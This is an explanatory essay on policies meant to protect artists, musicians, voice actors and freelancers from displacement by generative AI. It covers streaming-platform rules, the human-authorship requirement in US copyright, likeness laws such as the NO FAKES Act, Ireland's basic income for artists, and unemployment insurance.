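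Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from its recommendations probably protects some musicians' royalties, so it passes the displacement test for them. The size of the benefit is unknown because Deezer hasn't published a comparison with a similar service that recommends AI tracks freely. AI tracks might have a low share of listening because of the exclusion, or because people dislike most of the songs. The Star reports that AI bands have drawn millions of streams on Spotify without any disclosure of how the music was made, though that is a tiny number for such a large platform.

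None of this protects a composer who writes background music for advertisements, because an agency can generate a tune and use it in an advertisement without uploading it to a streaming service. The policy also does nothing about unpaid use, since Deezer excludes a fully generated track even if the developer paid for all the training data. Its main harm is to musicians whom the software flags by mistake and to people who make AI music that listeners would have enjoyed.

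### Why a company might want a human author

American copyright protects only what a person has created, so a company that generates a cartoon fox from a written description can't stop a rival from printing the same fox on lunchboxes. In March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had named an AI system as the sole author of a picture.

Most companies will involve people to some extent, so they need to know how much human involvement is enough. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. It had already refused to register a prize-winning picture that the artist Jason Allen made using at least 624 prompts, because he would not give up his claim to the AI-generated parts.

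People can copyright what they add to AI-generated work. In 2023, the US Copyright Office let Kris Kashtanova keep copyright in the words of a comic book and the arrangement of its pictures, but not in the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney. In 2025, it registered an image whose maker had chosen and combined dozens of AI-generated pieces. An illustrator who draws a fox by hand and then uses AI to colour it keeps her rights in whatever parts of her drawing remain visible.

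The value of those rights depends on how long a company wants to use the picture. A designer might charge a toy company $8,000 for its fox. If the company sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival will copy an unprotected fox and take $50,000 of its profit, the expected loss is:

0.2 × 50,000 = $10,000

Hiring the designer is then worth the money. But for a banner advertising a weekend sale, the expected loss might be a few dollars, because the sale will be over before anyone bothers to copy the picture, so the rule gives the company no reason to pay an illustrator $400. The same applies to a background image on a website and to early sketches that a film studio never shows to the public.

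Companies can limit the risk even for the fox. They could generate it and pay an artist $1,000 to redraw the face and clothes, which would give them rights in her changes. Trademark law can also stop competitors from using the fox as a brand, whoever drew it. A rival can't easily tell from the finished toy which parts are unprotected, so it may avoid copying any of them.

Translators get even less from the rule. If a publisher uses AI to translate a novel that is still in copyright, nobody else can legally sell that translation, because it contains the novelist's protected story. The publisher gets the protection it needs without hiring a translator. The lack of copyright in an AI translation would be a serious risk only for books that are out of copyright, such as *Don Quixote*.

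The rule therefore offers protection from displacement mainly to people who create characters, songs and stories that companies expect to sell for years. It costs taxpayers almost nothing. The main argument for relaxing it is that it also denies full copyright protection to artists who use AI with great care. It doesn't address unpaid use, because it concerns who owns the output, not what the developer copied. The rule is also American, and the incentive is weaker in Britain because British law has long given copyright in some computer-generated works to the person who arranged for their creation.

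### Rights over a face or voice

An actor's voice isn't a work, so copyright doesn't protect it. Two American voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the start-up Lovo, which they say paid them $1,200 and $400 for recordings, assured them that the uses would be limited, and then sold clones of their voices. In July 2025, a federal judge rejected their argument that the clones infringed copyright but let them pursue claims under New York's laws on likeness and consumer protection.

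Lawmakers are trying to give performers clearer rights. The table shows the main examples.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (United States) | Realistic digital replicas of anyone's voice or appearance | Passed a Senate committee in June 2026, blocked on the Senate floor in September |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Imitations of a person's voice, and tools made mainly to produce unauthorised replicas | In force since July 2024 |
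| Contract law on replicas (California) | Contracts that let a replica do work the performer would have done in person | In force since January 2025 |
| Digital replica law (Illinois) | Unauthorised replicas of a person's voice, image or likeness | In force since January 2025 |
| Copyright Act amendment (Denmark) | Realistic imitations of people and of artists' performances | Still a draft in June 2026, with a planned start on 1 July |

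The NO FAKES Act would give every individual, not just celebrities, a federal likeness right. People and companies would be liable for producing or distributing a replica of someone without consent (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The bill would also limit licences to ten years and allow penalties of up to $750,000 (Ground News, *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*).

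The ten-year limit is meant to help creators, who often sign their rights away. A young singer who needs a record deal might agree to almost anything, but under the bill she would regain control of her digital voice after ten years. California's law instead makes a replica clause unenforceable when three conditions are all met: the clause allows a replica to replace the performer's own work, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate for her. Union contracts contain similar rules on consent, but many voice actors work without a union contract.

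Opponents fear that platforms will remove too much. A company that risks a large penalty for leaving up an unauthorised replica, but little for deleting a lawful parody, will tend to delete. Ground News reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the technology trade group NetChoice oppose the bill. The 2026 version lets people contest a removal, and excludes non-profit libraries and archives and accredited schools and universities when they have no commercial purpose, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. These provisions reduce the risk of excessive removal but don't eliminate it, since few people who post a parody will want to enter a legal dispute to restore it.

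The committee approved the bill unanimously, but Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked Senator Marsha Blackburn's attempt to pass it on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress opens in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill would override future state laws on digital replicas, according to Piracy Monitor's *US bi-partisan support for AI deepfakes bill*, so states could lose the power to pass stronger protections.

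*Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, describes the two parts of Denmark's draft. One would protect everyone from having realistic imitations of their appearance or voice published without consent. The other would protect performers and artists against realistic digital reproductions of their performances. Satire and parody would generally remain legal. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out that this isn't copyright in the strict sense, because a face is not an original work, and that several other EU governments consider deepfakes too broad a problem for copyright law to handle.

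#### Why an illustrator's style is different

These laws all protect a person's identity, which legally doesn't include an illustrator's way of drawing. A generator that draws a tram in her colours and with her wobbly outlines hasn't copied her face or voice. Similarly, a guitarist can't object to a new solo that merely sounds like his playing, although a singer can object to a clone of her voice. Lawmakers could extend the right to cover style, but the illustrator could then also sue young artists who imitate her out of admiration.

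Likeness rights protect performers only when the customer wants that particular person. An audiobook publisher that clones a well-known narrator's voice would need her consent and would probably have to pay her. If it used an invented voice that resembles nobody's, she would have no claim. These rights can therefore protect performers with recognisable voices or faces from displacement, but they do little for the many narrators whom listeners couldn't name.

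Likeness rights solve only part of the problem of unpaid use. Like the union rules on replicas, they don't cover training on thousands of narrators to build an invented voice. But a narrator can demand payment if a developer sells a clone of her voice, whatever courts decide about the training.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts began as a three-year pilot in 2022 and paid 2,000 artists and other creative arts workers €325 a week, or €16,900 a year. Recipients could keep whatever they earned. The government chose them at random from the eligible applicants and followed 1,000 applicants who were not chosen, according to its *Groundbreaking Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme grants awarded*. Because the selection was random, comparing the two groups shows what the money changed.

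Smithsonian magazine's *Ireland Launches Its Permanent Income for the Arts Scheme* reports that recipients of Ireland's payment for artists generally spent more time on their art, produced more of it and felt better. The government's evaluation found that their income from art rose by more than €500 a month, while their income from other work fell by about €280. Many had apparently used the payment to cut back on other jobs. For an artist already losing copywriting work to AI, the payment would instead replace lost income.

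The evaluators estimated a social return of €1.39 for every €1 spent, a figure Particle.news repeated in *Ireland Makes Artists’ Basic Income Permanent, Applications Open in May*. Most of that return was the monetary value they assigned to artists' improved wellbeing, which is a real benefit but doesn't help the finance ministry pay for the scheme.

Ireland has now made the scheme permanent. It took applications in April and May 2026 and plans to start paying 2,000 artists before the end of the year. The payment lasts three years and then tapers off over three months. Hot Press' *New Basic Income for the Arts scheme to kick off* explains that an artist can receive it for only three years out of every six. The 2026 budget provides €18.27 million, enough for about 28 weeks of payments. A full year costs:

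325 × 52 × 2,000 = €33.8 million

The scheme doesn't save any commissions, and clients have the same reasons to use AI as before. But it lets some artists keep working when their art no longer pays the rent, which is closer to what displaced creators want than most forms of support. In that limited sense it passes the displacement test, but only for the 2,000 who get it, which leaves out even eligible artists who lose the draw.

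It also reaches the wrong people if the aim is to compensate for AI. The payment is for "Professional Artists who can demonstrate an active creative practice", according to the Irish government's invitation to apply. A painter who has never lost sales to AI can qualify, while someone who writes product descriptions for a living and has lost most of her clients probably can't unless she also writes poems or plays.

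A larger scheme would need more money. The 1 per cent levy that would pay ten million creators $34 each could instead pay Ireland's weekly amount to about 17,000 artists. This would help those artists substantially, but the rest of the ten million would get nothing for the use of their work. Taxpayers fund the Irish scheme, so it does not make AI companies pay extra for the work they use.

### Unemployment insurance and the freelancer

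The first brief in the Economic Policy Institute's playbook recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". This is sensible for creative workers, who often can't tell whether they lost a commission to AI or to a shrinking budget. A special benefit for victims of AI would require them to prove that AI was the cause. In *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, also opposes a separate AI programme. It cites the pandemic, when Congress added a patchwork of new schemes to a weak system instead of repairing it.

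Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance, and many have cut the amount, duration or coverage of benefits since the 2008 recession, according to NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*. Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October to set national minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks, rather than the usual maximum of 26, once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. US unemployment was last that high in 2020. Illustrators could lose most of their work without moving the national rate, so their losses would not trigger the longer benefits.

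Most freelancers can't claim ordinary unemployment insurance. Employers pay for it through a tax on wages, which clients don't owe on freelancers' fees. A freelance translator who loses every client usually won't qualify, but a staff designer who loses her job usually will, as will many film crew members and actors between productions, because they are employees.

Congress extended unemployment benefits to freelancers from 2020 to 2021. The rules worked badly for people with both wages and freelance income, who are common in the arts. A musician who had earned $30,000 from concerts and $6,000 from a part-time teaching job could receive a benefit based only on the $6,000. Congress later offered people in her position an extra $100 a week, but let states decide whether to take part.

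A permanent scheme would also have to decide when a freelancer is unemployed. An illustrator whose monthly income falls from $3,000 to $1,500 still has clients, so a strict rule wouldn't count her as unemployed. The scheme could replace half her loss, or $750 a month, but she could then increase her benefit by sending an invoice a few weeks late. Averaging her income over a year would make this harder, though she would wait longer for help.

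If clients paid the contributions, as employers do for staff, hiring an illustrator would become slightly more expensive, while the price of an image generator would not change. If freelancers paid them, they would lose part of an income that is already falling. Funding them through general taxation or a levy on AI companies would avoid both problems.

France has shown that unemployment insurance can suit irregular creative work. Its special scheme covers performers and technicians who move between short contracts, and they generally qualify after 507 hours of work in twelve months. But the scheme counts hours of paid employment, and an illustrator who sells finished pictures has no employer to record her hours. She would need a scheme based on earnings.
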